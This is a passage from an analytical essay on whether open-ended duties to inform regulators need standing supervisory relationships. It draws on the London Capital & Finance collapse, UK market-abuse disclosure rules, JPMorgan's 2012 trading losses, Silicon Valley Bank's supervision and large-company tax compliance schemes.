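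Gloster found several reasons why nobody connected the information about LCF. FCA staff concentrated on regulated activities, so the bonds got little attention. In July 2018 a supervisor dismissed allegations about LCF partly because they concerned its unregulated business. The advertising team treated each breach as a separate problem, and staff who handled LCF's documents had little training in reading accounts. The FCA's computer system also left LCF with the wrong supervisory team after June 2017. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive for much of this time, emphasised the volume of calls. In remarks reported by the Jersey Evening Post, he said that the contact centre received 200,000 a year and that the FCA had no system for picking out the warnings.

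The FCA came to investigate LCF partly by luck. Staff reviewing a draft prospectus had raised concerns in September 2018, but supervisors gave the case a low priority. In October an intelligence officer reading a report about another firm noticed a reference to LCF. Supervisors received the intelligence on 18 October, and the FCA visited LCF's offices 53 days later. At the rate in LCF's own business plan, investors would have paid in another £17 million to £26 million during those 53 days. Gloster accepted that the visit took careful planning but not that this excused the whole delay.

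In 2020 LCF's administrators estimated that investors might get back as little as 25% of their money, a loss of about £178 million before any compensation or later recoveries.

I don't think LCF proves that Principle 11 fails without a dedicated supervisor. The High Court found in 2024 that LCF had operated as a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. People running such a scheme would stay silent even if someone had explained the duty to them. A very clear threshold for reporting would probably not have helped either. The average bondholder had invested about £20,000, so a collapse on the scale the administrators feared would easily have met the FCA's current test of two consumers losing over £10,000 each.

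The LCF case is better evidence that a regulator needs a person or system to read everything it receives about a firm. A dedicated supervisor could do that, but LCF was far too small to qualify for one, and Northern Rock's supervisors also failed to use the information they had. Gloster recommended a cheaper remedy, a single electronic system that holds all the information about each firm and alerts supervisors to warning signs. The FCA's faster handling of simple cases will help only if the system can connect a caller's fifteenth complaint to the previous fourteen, because otherwise the FCA may just close the fifteenth sooner.

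### Listed companies: a duty that works through investors

Companies with publicly traded shares owe a different open-ended duty, although they have no dedicated supervisors. Article 17 of the UK Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. The regulation gives no exhaustive list of events that a company must disclose. Under Article 7, inside information is precise, is not yet public, relates to the company or its securities, and would be likely to affect the price of those securities significantly if it became public.

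The regulation explains the price effect in terms of information that a reasonable investor would be likely to use as part of the basis for an investment decision. This test makes the duty manageable because directors don't need to know what any particular official is worried about this year. If a company learns that a customer providing 30% of its revenue is about to leave, its directors can ask whether someone buying or selling the shares would take that into account. An investor's interest in the value of the shares is also much narrower than the FCA's interest in a firm, which covers consumers, competition, crime and the health of markets.

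Companies may delay publication to protect a legitimate interest, such as a negotiation, if the delay isn't likely to mislead the public and they can keep the information confidential. They must tell the FCA about the delay once they have published, and explain it in writing if the FCA asks.

Market prices then provide feedback. If a company's shares fall by a quarter after an announcement, its directors learn that investors cared about the news, and the FCA has an obvious reason to ask when the board first knew. Other companies can learn from this too. The evidence is imperfect, because prices move for many reasons and the legal test concerns what was likely before publication. The FCA's guidance sets no percentage change that always counts as significant.

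In 2017, for example, the FCA fined Tejoori, a small investment company, £70,000 under Article 17 for failing to announce promptly that it was selling a stake in another business for much less than the value in its accounts. Tejoori's shares had risen on speculation about the sale, and they fell when it disclosed the terms. The FCA did not have to show that an official had previously told Tejoori to report the sale.

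Courts have settled some of the harder questions about what counts as inside information. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), about the early departure of Daimler's chief executive, the European Court of Justice held that a step towards a future event can itself be inside information. In *Hannam v FCA* (2014), a UK tribunal held that a price effect is "likely" if there is a real prospect of it, even if it is not more probable than not. Both cases arose under earlier rules with a similar definition of inside information, and lawyers still use them to advise companies.

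The FCA monitors listed companies' announcements, and companies on AIM, London's market for smaller businesses, must keep a nominated adviser, a private firm that guides them on the rules. The adviser doesn't need access to a regulator's private concerns, because the test, the prices and the judgments are all public. This distinguishes the arrangement from a standing supervisory relationship, which it could otherwise resemble.

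### Could this work for information meant only for a regulator?

The legal test would be the easiest part to copy. A law could require firms to report anything likely to make a reasonable official with stated aims change how they oversee the firm. This would be clearer than referring only to what the regulator expects, especially if the aims were few. But officials with several aims may disagree about what matters, and a firm can't check its guess against a market price.

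Case law would also develop slowly, because courts would get few chances to explain the test. There were only seven fines on firms in a year, and many enforcement cases end in settlement. Reports to a regulator are mostly secret, whereas anyone can read a listed company's announcement and compare it with later events.

A regulator could replace some of this feedback. It could tell each firm whether a report was useful, and publish anonymised examples of reports it did and didn't want. Section 348 allows publication if nobody can identify the firm from the examples. After a serious failure, the regulator could also compare what the firm knew with what it had reported, and publish the lessons. This would take skilled staff, but they wouldn't need to spend years with one firm.

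Article 17 is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that every open-ended disclosure duty needs a standing relationship. It is weaker evidence about duties to inform only a regulator, because it relies so heavily on investors. Its methods should transfer best where people can measure harm in a common unit, as the FCA now does with redress and consumer losses. They would help much less with a matter that has not yet harmed anyone, such as a bank's slowly worsening culture or an AI developer's discovery that an unreleased model behaves strangely. A firm facing such a matter would have more reason to want an official it could ask.

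## JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses: withheld information at a closely supervised bank

Unlike London Capital & Finance, JPMorgan Chase had a regulator that had told it in writing what to report. In 2010 the FSA, the FCA's predecessor, singled out one of the bank's London offices for closer supervision and listed the developments it wanted to hear about. Two years later that office lost billions of dollars, and the FSA heard little about the trouble until it was public. In its *Final Notice* (2013), the FCA fined the bank £137.6 million, partly for breaching Principle 11. American examiners also worked inside the bank throughout, and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what they missed.

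### A portfolio too large to sell

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. From 2006, its London staff ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work rather like insurance. The buyer pays premiums, and the seller compensates the buyer if a company fails to pay its debts. The contracts change in value daily as opinions of the companies change, so either side can lose money long before any company defaults.

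The bank originally built the portfolio to protect itself in a bad economy. By late 2011 senior managers wanted to shrink it, because new capital rules were about to make it expensive to hold. But the bank estimated that getting rid of 35% of it would incur $516 million in trading costs alone. In early 2012 the traders enlarged the portfolio instead. They bought protection against defaults by risky companies, and paid for it by selling about five times as much protection on safer ones. They expected gains on one side to offset losses on the other. By the end of March, they had sold about $157 billion more protection than they had bought, up from $51 billion at the start of the year.

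The two sides did not offset each other, and the position was so large that the traders could not easily sell it. They hid some of the losses from their own managers by valuing the contracts at favourable prices. On 16 March they estimated that they had understated the portfolio's losses by almost $500 million, but they reported a loss of only $4 million that day. On 6 April the Wall Street Journal published an article about the "London Whale" and the size of the bank's positions. The portfolio lost $412 million on the next trading day, and had lost $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

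### What the regulators had asked for

The London office came under "close and continuous" supervision in October 2010. On 9 November the FSA wrote to the bank asking to be kept informed of matters including significant growth or change in the office's portfolios, significant changes in its appetite for risk, and material changes to its risk limits or strategy.

The FSA's main contact there was Achilles Macris, who ran the office. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2016), which fined Macris £792,900, records that he received a copy of the letter and understood that the FSA expected more detailed and more frequent disclosure. The letter plainly covered the near tripling of the portfolio's net position, so the bank can't easily blame its silence on not knowing what the FSA wanted.

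The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners stationed at JPMorgan, according to the Senate subcommittee. The examiners relied on their legal right to inspect the bank's records, not on Principle 11, which is a UK rule. The OCC's side of the case is therefore evidence about close supervision, but not about an open-ended duty to disclose.

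### What the bank knew and what it told them

The table combines the FCA's two notices with the subcommittee's findings about the OCC.

| 2012 | What people at the bank knew | What the bank told the FSA | What the bank told the OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | The portfolio had lost about $100 million, and the office had broken risk limits. | Nothing about these problems. | It planned to shrink the portfolio. |
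| 28 March | Losses were about $290 million, and senior managers had largely halted trading. | Losses were about $200 million, and the portfolio was now balanced. | Little, because regular reports omitted the portfolio's results and some had stopped arriving. |
| 10 April | Losses were about $610 million and could pass $1 billion that day. | Nothing material had changed since 28 March. | The trades were a hedge and no cause for concern. |
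| Early to mid-May | The investment bank's specialists valued the portfolio at least $767 million lower than the traders had. | Some of what it had held back, but nothing about its valuation reviews. | The portfolio had large losses, though the bank at first denied valuing it wrongly. |

The meeting on 28 March was a routine quarterly one about the whole London office. The bank gave the FSA figures showing that the office's value at risk, an estimate of the most it was likely to lose over a fixed period in normal markets, had fallen from about $92 million in January to $48 million. It fell mainly because the bank had changed the model it used for this portfolio, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the change. The FCA later found that the new model contained significant errors.

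The bank itself asked for the call on 10 April, to correct what it considered misleading press reports. Macris led the call, which lasted about 20 minutes and followed speaking points the bank had drafted to reassure people. Eleven days earlier, the office's London managers had written in an internal email that they were "in crisis mode".

On 10 May, the bank told stock market analysts that it had found "many errors, sloppiness and bad judgement". It did not give the FSA, its UK supervisor, the details of the most serious problems until a meeting on 14 May.

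The FSA then became much more insistent. On 23 May it told the bank that its "appetite for further surprises was close to zero". At a meeting on 6 June it asked whether the London office and the investment bank valued their contracts consistently, and the bank replied that valuations of like-for-like products "were not far off". On 20 June senior managers discussed the valuations with the FSA again, but did not mention that they had begun to doubt the figures or had seen evidence of possible serious misconduct. They told the FSA of their concerns on 2 July.

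### Withholding, not asking and depending on selected information

The evidence that the bank withheld information is strong. The FCA matched what the bank's representatives left out of the March meeting with emails they had received a day or two earlier. Their reasons are less clear. In 2013 the FCA concluded that the London managers had deliberately misled the FSA on the April call. In 2016 it described Macris's failure in the same meeting and call as negligent. It also acknowledged that the bank had told the FSA in March about a $200 million loss and problems balancing the portfolio. The FCA gave Macris an extra discount on the fine under a provision for cases whose nature or seriousness has changed substantially.

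Some of the later withholding may have been an honest mistake. On 14 May, the managers who took over the portfolio said nothing about the valuation reviews because they wrongly believed that the bank had resolved the issue. A clearer expectation might have helped them, since people who think a problem is resolved may not realise that a supervisor would still want to know about it.

The OCC's examiners also failed to pursue information they already had. The subcommittee found that the Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank disclosed breaches in its regular risk reports to the OCC, but examiners did not investigate them. They also received notice that a new model would cut the office's value at risk by 44%, and did not question it. When some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving, they didn't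 notice. After the newspaper articles in April, they asked about the trades but initially accepted the bank's assurances.

It is harder to judge whether the FSA failed to ask. On 28 March it heard that the portfolio was losing money while the office's measured risk had almost halved. That combination was odd enough to warrant a question, and neither notice records one. But the FCA wrote both notices to explain penalties against others, so it had little reason to list questions its predecessor should have asked. The subcommittee, by contrast, set out to examine the OCC's performance as well as the bank's.

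Both regulators also depended on information that the bank had selected. The OCC often received figures for the whole Chief Investment Office, which made one portfolio's losses hard to see. Even examiners stationed in the building learned about the portfolio mainly from documents that the bank chose to compile and send. The subcommittee also found that the bank had for a time stopped giving the OCC daily profit figures for its investment bank, because chief executive Jamie Dimon thought they were too much information. Those figures concerned a different business, but the episode suggests that even a routine supply of data can depend on a bank's goodwill.

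Better questions might not have ended the FSA's dependence on the bank's own account. When the FSA asked about valuations in June, it received a reassuring answer that it could not check from that account. JPMorgan's senior managers had a similar problem, because one of their reviews in May relied partly on explanations from the traders whose valuations it was checking. Internal auditors found that a $17 million correction to the March valuations should have been $307 million, but they did not tell senior management. A regulator that dealt only with senior managers would not have heard about it, however candid they were.

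The portfolio's trading partners had information that could have exposed the problem. By 20 April there were 14 disputes in which they valued contracts less favourably than the London office did. One partner pointed out that its valuations closely matched those of JPMorgan's investment bank and differed only from those of the Chief Investment Office. Regulators who collected records from both sides of these trades could have compared them without relying on Macris or anyone else at JPMorgan.

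These failures call for different remedies. Penalties may discourage withholding, but they don't help an examiner without time to read 330 warnings. More examiners might get through the warnings, but they would still need a source of information that the bank did not control. More meetings with the same managers would probably have been the least useful change.

### What the relationship did and did not change

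The JPMorgan case doesn't settle whether an open-ended duty needs a standing relationship, but it is evidence against the assumption that firms stay silent mainly because they don't know what to report. The bank did not report the portfolio's growth, even though the FSA's letter would have brought q, the chance that the regulator expected notice of it, close to 1 in the invented calculation of when a firm reports.

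One possible reason is that the people running the portfolio hoped to fix the problem before reporting it. The portfolio had lost about $400 million in the first half of 2009, but the traders kept to their strategy and ended the year with a healthy profit. Anyone who remembered that might have thought it premature to alarm the regulator in March 2012. Explaining the duty more clearly does little to remove the temptation to wait, and a friendly relationship with the regulator may strengthen it, because managers don't want to disappoint an official they will meet again next quarter.

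The supervisory relationship did make the omission easier to prove. The FCA could point to a letter that asked for certain information and a dated meeting at which the bank had an obvious opportunity to provide it. The FCA also treated the closer supervisory relationship as aggravating the bank's breach of Principle 11. It identified no aggravating factors when it calculated Macris's fine, but it described his failings as particularly serious partly because he knew about the relationship.

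The documents support only a modest version of this point. Much of the proof came from internal emails showing what people knew, which investigators could have obtained even from a bank without dedicated supervisors. JPMorgan and Macris both settled, so no tribunal had to decide how much the letter mattered. The record of the meeting and call also did not establish whether anyone had intended to mislead the FSA, since the FCA's two notices treat the same events so differently.

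The fine is poor evidence of how seriously the FCA took JPMorgan's failure to inform it, because the fine also covered bad risk management, unreliable valuations and improper market conduct. It would have been £196.6 million without a discount for early settlement. The FCA noted in its announcement that US authorities had imposed another $700 million in penalties. The largest was $300 million from the OCC, which OCC (2013) attributed to unsafe and unsound practices related to the trading.

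The FCA also faulted the bank for omissions that the November 2010 letter may not have covered. It held that the bank should have told it, without being asked, about breaches of risk limits, trading losses and an order to stop trading. The items the FCA quotes from the letter mention changes to risk limits, but none of these. This counts against the argument that firms can know what to report only if a supervisor has told them, because a bank can realise without a letter that its regulator would want to hear about a portfolio in crisis.

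The strongest evidence for the argument is that Macris would have had to say very little. The FCA said that even a "high level and generalised indication" of concern would have allowed the FSA to ask its own questions. Such a brief warning is useful only if the recipient knows the firm well enough to follow it up, which an official in a contact centre probably would not. A standing relationship can therefore make an open-ended duty easier to meet, because the firm doesn't have to work out every detail the regulator might want.

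Supervisors also added to what the bank had to report as events unfolded. The FSA did not specify a subject when it made its remark about surprises, but the FCA concluded that, given that remark, the bank should have disclosed the results of its valuation reviews in June. The bank did not tell the FSA that it had doubts about the valuations until 40 days after the remark.

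## US bank supervision: Silicon Valley Bank and the measured effects of close attention

JPMorgan withheld information about a troubled portfolio from its supervisors. In contrast, supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, had been writing to it about its weaknesses for years when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank and SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed the failure that April and, unusually, released confidential letters it had sent the bank. The case shows how much or how little a regulator gains from knowing about a problem, but it can't show how well an open-ended duty works, because the review's findings don't depend on any rule like Principle 11.

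### What the supervisors knew

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, roughly twice the industry average, the law professor Daniel Tarullo notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). Uninsured depositors can lose money if a bank fails, so they have good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of their money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose very quickly in 2022.

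On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

SVB then had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Each finding was a formal written notice telling SVB to fix a particular problem. The oldest dated from June 2019. Six concerned liquidity, and in three from May 2022 supervisors criticised the board, the internal auditors and the whole risk-management programme.

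Only one of the 31 findings concerned interest-rate risk, while fifteen concerned technology, data or outside suppliers. Supervisors issued the interest-rate finding less than four months before the bank failed, although SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. They had noticed deficiencies in this area in three successive annual examinations, but had raised them only as advice. They also misjudged how likely depositors were to leave, partly because a standard measure made SVB's large uninsured accounts look like a stable source of funding.

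The supervisors knew that SVB was badly run, but for a long time they didn't grasp how much damage higher interest rates could do to a bank whose depositors might all leave at once. More disclosure by SVB would probably not have helped them much, because bank analysts already knew about the losses on its bonds.

By the end of 2022 the supervisors had come much closer to identifying the danger. On 1 December they sent senior officials a memo about how SVB would cope with a recession. According to the Federal Reserve, they wrote that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure, that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that selling bonds to repay depositors could mean large losses. SVB failed in much this way 14 weeks later.

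### From a new team to an undelivered agreement

Until 2021 the Federal Reserve treated SVB as a regional bank. About eight people supervised it, mostly from a pool of examiners used to smaller banks, and their scheduled hours on it fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020. In February 2021 SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold for closer supervision. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks that carry out day-to-day supervision, began setting up a dedicated team in March and asked for 20 people. The team took over in July and had 15 full-time staff by December 2022.

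The new team found problems quickly. On 2 November 2021 it issued the six liquidity findings, and that autumn it considered rating SVB's governance as deficient. It decided not to, in agreement with officials at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, largely because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The Board also let the team postpone its first ratings by six months. The team downgraded SVB on 17 August 2022, 288 days after the liquidity findings. This was the bank's first downgrade since at least 2017.

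A rating that low normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which a bank agrees to fix its problems. Officials from several bodies spent more than seven months preparing one for SVB, partly because they were unsure whether to wait for further examination results. SVB failed before they delivered it.

Supervisors also tolerated a breach of the rules. From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to survive its own stress test, and it repeatedly fell short. It called the shortfall "operational", and the supervisors accepted this. The review concluded that the supervisors should have demanded immediate action. SVB's managers had also switched to milder assumptions in the test, which made the results look better.

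One disclosure did seem to speed up a supervisory finding, though not the downgrade planned after it. SVB had expected rising interest rates to increase its income from interest, but in October 2022 its managers told supervisors that they now expected that income to fall. The supervisors issued their finding on interest-rate risk the following month and planned another downgrade, which they had not completed when the bank failed.

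Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator learns of 80 of every 100 serious problems and acts in time on a quarter of them, preventing 20. If it learned of all 100 and still acted in time on a quarter, it would prevent 25. If it still learned of only 80 but acted in time on half, it would prevent 40. This difference matters when deciding where to spend a regulator's money, because a disclosure duty, however well firms understand it, can only increase the number of problems the regulator learns of.

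### Disagreement about why supervisors were slow

In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed a change of policy after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, for example, staff told SVB to expect an enforcement action over its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. A bank that sees this may reasonably take its supervisors' other warnings less seriously.

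Banks dispute this explanation. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, argued that supervisors were assertive enough but focused on SVB's processes instead of the risks that could make it fail. The trade group has an interest in lighter supervision, but the Federal Reserve's review also has limits. The Federal Reserve was judging itself, finished in less than seven weeks, and criticised policies set by earlier leaders.

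I think both explanations are partly right. Few of the 31 findings concerned the bonds and depositors that brought down the bank, which supports Newell's explanation. The 288 days support the Federal Reserve's, because the team had already found fundamental problems with liquidity and still waited. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth in the years before the dedicated team arrived.

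### Why Tarullo expects this to happen again

In July 2026 Tarullo argued that supervision is prone to periodic, serious failure even under leaders who want it to be rigorous. As a Federal Reserve governor, he had overseen its bank supervision for most of the period between 2009 and 2017.

He argues first that Congress has told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but has never said how safe. That mattered less when supervisors had few detailed rules and decided for themselves how to trade off more lending against fewer failures. Capital and liquidity rules now set that trade-off, and it is unclear how much more supervisors should demand of a bank that complies. SVB's capital was well above the minimum because the rules let it ignore the fall in the value of bonds it didn't plan to sell.

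Tarullo proposes that supervisors protect the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve, by looking for ways a compliant bank is riskier than the rules assume. This is a sensible aim, and SVB would have been an easy case, but the proposal still leaves a lot to judgement.

In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) describe supervision as a continuing negotiation between bankers and officials over who bears financial risk, within deliberately vague rules. If they are right, the lack of a standard results more from the purpose of supervision than from neglect, which is a reason to doubt that anyone will settle the matter for good.

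An open-ended disclosure duty can work without a complete theory of how safe a bank should be, because the supervisor only has to tell the bank what it wants to hear about. But an official who isn't sure which risks are acceptable will also find it hard to say which changes in those risks are worth reporting.

The second part of Tarullo's argument is that hardly anyone can tell whether supervisors are doing well. Banks complain about excessive supervision, sometimes to Congress, but nobody outside notices when a supervisor overlooks a bad risk model, and the consequences may not appear until a shock years later. Senior officials have a milder version of the same problem, because they know far less about a bank than the supervisors who work with it. In 2022 the Board rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team's ability. SVB failed within months, so the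 Board's assessment is fairly good evidence for Tarullo's argument.

Leaders who can't observe supervisors directly tend to give them lists of priorities. Supervisors then have an incentive to work through the list, because their superiors can check whether they have done so. A supervisor who neglects it to pursue an unfamiliar worry risks a reprimand now, whereas even if they ignore the worry, the bank will probably not fail while they are responsible for it. Supervisors have described these incentives to Tarullo over the years, though he admits that his survey was unscientific. A longer list also leaves less time for problems that aren't on it.

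This counts against the idea that dedicated supervisors can explain an open-ended duty, because if supervisors themselves follow a list, a bank that watches them closely will learn the list.

Politics adds to the problem, because few people want banks to lend less in good times. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance on the risks of lending against commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after large losses on such loans.

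Tarullo takes it as a bad sign for the reliability of supervision that three large US banks, ranked 14th, 16th and 29th by size, failed within a few months in 2023. This is slightly weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because he describes the third, of First Republic, as a classic case of contagion from the other two. He also accepts that case studies of failed banks leave out every bank that supervisors rescued from its own mistakes, and that hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish. He still thinks supervision does real good, but argues that it breaks down too often for rules to rely on it as heavily as they do.

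Tarullo's most ambitious suggestion is to have an AI model search supervisory and financial data for warning signs, and to require supervisors to record what they did about each one. The recording requirement seems to me more important, because a model that Federal Reserve staff in Washington already used had flagged a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and nobody followed it up.

### Fewer supervisors with a narrower brief

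US regulators have lightened supervision since 2025. Tarullo cites press reports of a 30% cut in the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff and of job losses at the OCC. Agency leaders have told supervisors to focus on "material financial risks" and pay less attention to banks' processes and paperwork. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for examinations that compare the same practice across several banks.

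The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. A bank can now count as well managed even if supervisors rate its governance and controls as deficient, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. SVB had this combination of ratings in August 2022. Under the new system, it would have kept its well-managed status despite the only downgrade that its supervisors delivered to the parent company.

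The case for the change of emphasis is reasonable. SVB's supervisors spent a lot of time on process, and a team told to think only about large financial risks might have noticed the problem with the bonds sooner. Tarullo agrees that supervisors sometimes make needless demands about procedures. But process and financial risk are hard to separate at a bank like SVB, which responded to bad results by changing the assumptions in its models. Finding the risk meant checking those assumptions, which is a matter of process. Outsiders probably won't learn which kinds of checking have stopped until the next shock.

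A relationship with a regulator is also less useful to a firm if the regulator's priorities change with each administration. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. Supervisors at those agencies would then have more reason to drop a concern that the administration disliked, and firms would have less reason to volunteer information about that concern.

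### What happens when banks get more or less attention

Case studies can't show whether close supervision works on average. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure this, uses records of how supervisors spent their time. Each Reserve Bank has its own staff, who give extra attention to the largest banks in their district. A bank of a given size might rank third in one district and tenth in another, and so get more attention in the first for reasons that have little to do with its risk. The paper matches top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

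The banks that got more attention had safer loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits. This is encouraging, because the usual objection to close supervision is that it makes banks too cautious to be useful.

It is less clear how much extra attention produced these results. A summary of an early draft on Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50% more supervisory hours. One estimate in slides from the New York Fed, based on about 14,800 observations, implies roughly 70% more. The research compares banks that received more supervision with banks that received somewhat less, not banks that have their own supervisors with banks that have none. The largest banks in a district may also differ from their matches in ways the researchers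 couldn't measure.

An office move in 1983 provides a cleaner test of supervision's effects. The office that supervised savings and loan associations (deposit-taking mortgage lenders, also called thrifts) in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff didn't go with it. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) compared the thrifts this office oversaw with others. The thrifts that had lost their examiners took more risks, and more of them later failed.

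The move was unrelated to how risky the thrifts were, which makes it much more likely that losing examiners caused the change. The result may not fully apply to a large modern bank, though. Many thrifts in the 1980s had little capital left to lose and could take risks with insured deposits, so they had unusually strong reasons to misbehave when supervision weakened. The region's property market also boomed and crashed, which complicates any comparison with thrifts elsewhere.

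In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela (2021) studied a similar loss, the closure of banks' nearest OCC field offices. The affected banks paid out cash and took on more debt relative to their capital than comparable banks did. Officials in a more distant office still had the same legal powers, so proximity itself seems to have restrained the banks, perhaps because local officials picked up information that didn't reach the files.

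None of these three studies measured what banks told their supervisors. A bank may take fewer risks because examiners are more likely to notice them, or because examiners give it good advice, without volunteering any information. The studies support spending money on supervision, but they only indirectly support the claim that firms need a supervisor in order to understand a duty to disclose.

*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Anna Costello, João Granja and Joseph Weber, 2019) came closest to measuring disclosure. It compared how leniently state and federal regulators rated the same banks. Banks with stricter state regulators were more likely to have to correct their financial reports by lowering the income they had claimed.

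Even this study doesn't show whether managers volunteer information that no form requires, which is the behaviour that matters here. The banks had to file the corrected reports anyway, so the corrections show regulators enforcing accuracy. The study also measures how strict a regulator is rather than how closely it supervises, and a regulator could be strict with a bank it visits once a year. The findings are evidence about a bank's chance of being caught, but not about whether close supervision helps the bank understand what to report.

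A better study would count how often firms volunteer serious problems that aren't listed in any rule, before and after they gain or lose their own supervisor. The FCA could do this now, because it is giving more firms a dedicated contact. The FCA would have to judge which reports were useful, and firms that get a contact may differ from those that don't, but even a rough count would address the question more directly than the evidence above.

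### Capture, and rules meant to prevent it

More contact with banks might also make supervisors softer on them. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to bankers, were afraid to speak up, and sought agreement so persistently that their conclusions lost force. The New York Fed did not publish it at the time. The SVB review found no unethical behaviour by supervisors, but it too described a culture where the need for consensus slowed their work.

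Supervisors can be slow without being captured by the bank they oversee. SVB's supervisory team considered a downgrade in 2021, but it agreed with other officials that they didn't yet have enough evidence to overturn such a recent rating. Measures to stop supervisors from becoming too friendly with bankers would not have helped.

Tarullo accepts that some supervisors come to think like the bankers they meet every day, but doubts that capture explains most failures. He is especially sceptical that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of a job, since a bank has more use for someone rigorous. He cites David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise, which becomes more valuable when enforcement gets tougher. The study of closed field offices is also evidence against a simple account of capture. If local officials had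 mostly been protecting the banks near them, closing their offices should have made those banks safer.

US regulators nonetheless have rules against capture. For a year after leaving, a senior examiner generally can't work for a bank they recently supervised. Regulators also rotate the official in charge of supervising a large bank, typically after about five years. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks.

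There is little direct evidence that either rule works. A one-year ban removes the quickest reward for leniency, but if Lucca and colleagues are right, few supervisors were lenient for that reason. The ban could also do some harm by deterring capable people who expect to work in banking later. But it costs little and may increase public trust in supervisors.

Rotation has a more plausible benefit and a larger drawback. The team that took over SVB's supervision in 2021 found within months what the old one had missed or tolerated. But the change wasn't a routine rotation, and it also brought more staff and higher standards, so it can't isolate the effect of new supervisors. The new team also needed time to get to know the bank, and it inherited a satisfactory rating that officials, including the team itself, were reluctant to overturn. A regulator that rotates its supervisors could avoid some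 of these problems by letting a new team reopen any rating in its first few months without having to prove that its predecessors were wrong.

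## Large-company tax: open disclosure to a named official

A large company that tells a tax authority about a doubtful deduction can get an early answer in return about how much tax it owes, whereas a bank that tells its supervisor about a problem can expect awkward questions and perhaps a demand for more capital. Tax authorities call schemes built on this exchange cooperative compliance. The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) cites an international estimate that 72% of tax authorities use some version of it.

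The UK scheme is the most useful test of whether a disclosure duty needs a relationship, because the relationships came first. The UK adopted cooperative compliance in 2006, and Parliament added a specific duty to disclose in 2022.

### The UK's Customer Compliance Managers

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, assigns a named official, called a Customer Compliance Manager, to each of about 2,000 large business groups, most with annual UK turnover above £200 million. In March 2025 there were 168 managers, each responsible for an average of 12 businesses.

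HMRC expects these businesses to disclose tax risks as they arise, and encourages them to discuss complex or valuable transactions before they file a return. There is no general definition of what is worth raising. The two sides work it out in regular conversations and in a periodic review. After the review, the manager rates the business's tax risk. In March 2025, 1,084 businesses were rated low risk and ten were rated high risk.

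The company learns early how HMRC would tax a transaction. It may also face less scrutiny, because HMRC uses the ratings to assign staff, and *HM Revenue and Customs Large Business* lists openness among the behaviours that reduce risk. In the invented calculation of when a firm reports, the cost of reporting, c, is negative for a company that badly wants an answer, so the company will report whatever the penalty for silence.

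About a third of the 1,812 investigations HMRC opened into large businesses in 2024-25, or roughly 600, began with a company's own disclosure. The National Audit Office treats the figure as indicative only, because caseworkers record the origin of cases inconsistently. Some of the disclosures also arose during risk reviews, where a question from the manager may have prompted them. Still, outsiders have no comparable figure for banks.

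### The American and Dutch schemes

In the United States, companies apply to join the Compliance Assurance Process, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched in 2005. According to the IRS's *Compliance assurance process (CAP)*, participants must promptly disclose material items, the uncertain tax positions they report on a special schedule, and certain transactions that the IRS requires taxpayers to flag. Participants must also complete standard templates about dealings between companies in their group.

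The IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process* lists the application papers, which provide a starting point for deciding what is material. They include the company's initial list of issues, a questionnaire about its internal tax controls and a memorandum of understanding. An IRS account coordinator is the company's contact. The IRS (2026) says the company gains greater certainty because the two sides resolve issues before the company files its return.

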